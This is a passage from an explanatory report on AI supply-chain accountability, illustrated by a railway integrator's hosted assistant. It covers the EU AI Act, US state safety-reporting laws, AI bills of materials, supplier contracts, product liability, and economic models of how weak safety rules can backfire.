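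Article 25 may not help a railway supplier even then. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes EU rail law in a list of product laws for which only a few of the Act's articles apply, and Article 25 is not one of them. The assistant might not count as a safety component in any case. According to a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), tools meant only for user assistance or service efficiency do not perform a safety function. But the definition still covers a component whose failure endangers people, so a lawyer could argue either way about a tool that can postpone the repair of a cracked rail.

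For products that the high-risk rules do cover, an unannounced update could have legal consequences. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. A supplier's update could arguably qualify, even if the integrator changed nothing. An integrator that described expected updates and its tests for them in the original assessment would have a stronger argument that the update was not a substantial modification.

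Accident reports mostly go to governments. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. An integrator using the same model might not hear about an incident until later, if at all.

American state laws require developers to publish more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027 and adds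 annual independent audits from 2028.

California's release reports come closest to the notice the integrator needs, but they would not cover a small update, a compressed copy on another company's servers or a changed safeguard. Any of these could affect how the assistant reads an abbreviation. The frameworks are about catastrophes, which California's law defines as causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and most derailments do far less harm.

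### Bills of materials and contracts

An integrator with no legal right to be told when a supplier changes something has to get suppliers to agree to tell it, so it first needs to know who they are. An AI bill of materials would help, and SPDX and CycloneDX, two established formats for listing software components, now have fields for models and data. Such a list could name companies beyond the integrator's "accountability horizon", a term from Cobbe and colleagues that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses for the limit on what a firm can see past its direct contracts.

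The list is accurate only if the supplier's declaration is. An entry for the endpoint that Parikh caught would presumably have read "Llama 4 Maverick". For a hosted part, the integrator should therefore add the date and result of the last identity check.

A useful contract would require notice of changes to the model, its host, its settings and its safeguards, and would keep the old version running while the integrator retests. It would also let an independent reviewer inspect the change records. Negotiated contracts are usually confidential, so the evidence of what suppliers grant comes mainly from their public terms and their conduct:

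- **Notice.** Anthropic's published policy has promised at least 60 days' warning before it retires a public model. That did not help with the sudden suspension of Fable 5. Lambda and Nebius would not describe suspected changes even afterwards.
- **Audit.** Anthropic let METR read unpublished risk material, but on terms that Anthropic set and for a public review. An ordinary customer has much less to bargain with.
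- **Liability.** Standard terms for online services commonly limit the supplier's liability to about a year's fees. If the integrator pays £60,000 a year and a derailment costs £20 million, the limit would cover 0.3 per cent of the loss.

EU banks are better placed than the integrator because the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires their supplier registers, also prescribes contract terms. Suppliers of critical services must report developments that could materially affect their ability to deliver, and must allow inspections and audits. No equivalent rule covers the integrator's contract for the hosted model, but the integrator could propose the same terms to the provider and see which ones it refuses.

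A contract also cannot settle what the companies owe to an injured passenger. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, extends strict liability to makers of defective components and software. In principle, the passenger could therefore claim against the model's provider as well as the integrator. But according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it is difficult to hold the provider of a defective model liable under product liability law. The paper also restates a standard result from the economics of accidents, that if several companies could each reduce a risk, any company that faces no liability will tend to do too little.

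### Rules for one end of the supply chain

A regulator could make the product less safe by putting every duty on the integrator, even though the integrator's knowledge of the railway makes that a reasonable choice. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show how this could happen in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system to some level of safety, a downstream firm improves it, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either or both.

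In the simplest version of their model, revenue equals the product's final safety level, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose the two firms have agreed to split the revenue equally. With no regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each firm earns a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the downstream firm to reach 0.49. The developer can add nothing, and the downstream firm will reach 0.49 alone, because it still makes a tiny profit (0.245 − 0.2401) and would earn nothing by leaving the market. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule. With this split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect, and the lowest cuts safety by about a quarter.

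Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum of this kind exists in the simple model whenever both firms get a share of the revenue. It has to be a weak rule, which Laufer defines in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* as one that demands no more than the firms would have achieved anyway. A minimum above that level cannot backfire. Duties on both firms can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the downstream firm 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25. The duties let each firm rely on the other and so invest more, as it would have liked to do.

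The model assumes that safety is a single quantity, that safer products earn more, and that regulators enforce the minimum strictly. It also assumes that the downstream firm can add whatever safety the developer leaves out, which the integrator often can't do.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several competing downstream firms, with safety improving as companies collect more training data. Unlike in Laufer's model, a minimum safety standard for the downstream firms never lowers the provider's investment and can raise it. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer's simplified costs and lack of direct modelling of competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. Laufer's firms fix their shares before anyone invests, whereas Tsoy's provider invests first and then negotiates its fee, so it can charge more for a safer model.

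Tsoy still finds that the provider may invest too little, because it cannot collect the full value of its safety work. He also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only lower-impact errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. His more optimistic result is therefore weak evidence about derailments. Neither paper tests its predictions on real companies, so the size of the effect is unknown.

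Both models cover how much each company spends on safety, and neither includes a duty to pass on information. Such a duty would take the provider little effort to meet, because it already knows what it changed and when. Without that information, the integrator would need thousands of test runs to look for the change, and could still miss it.
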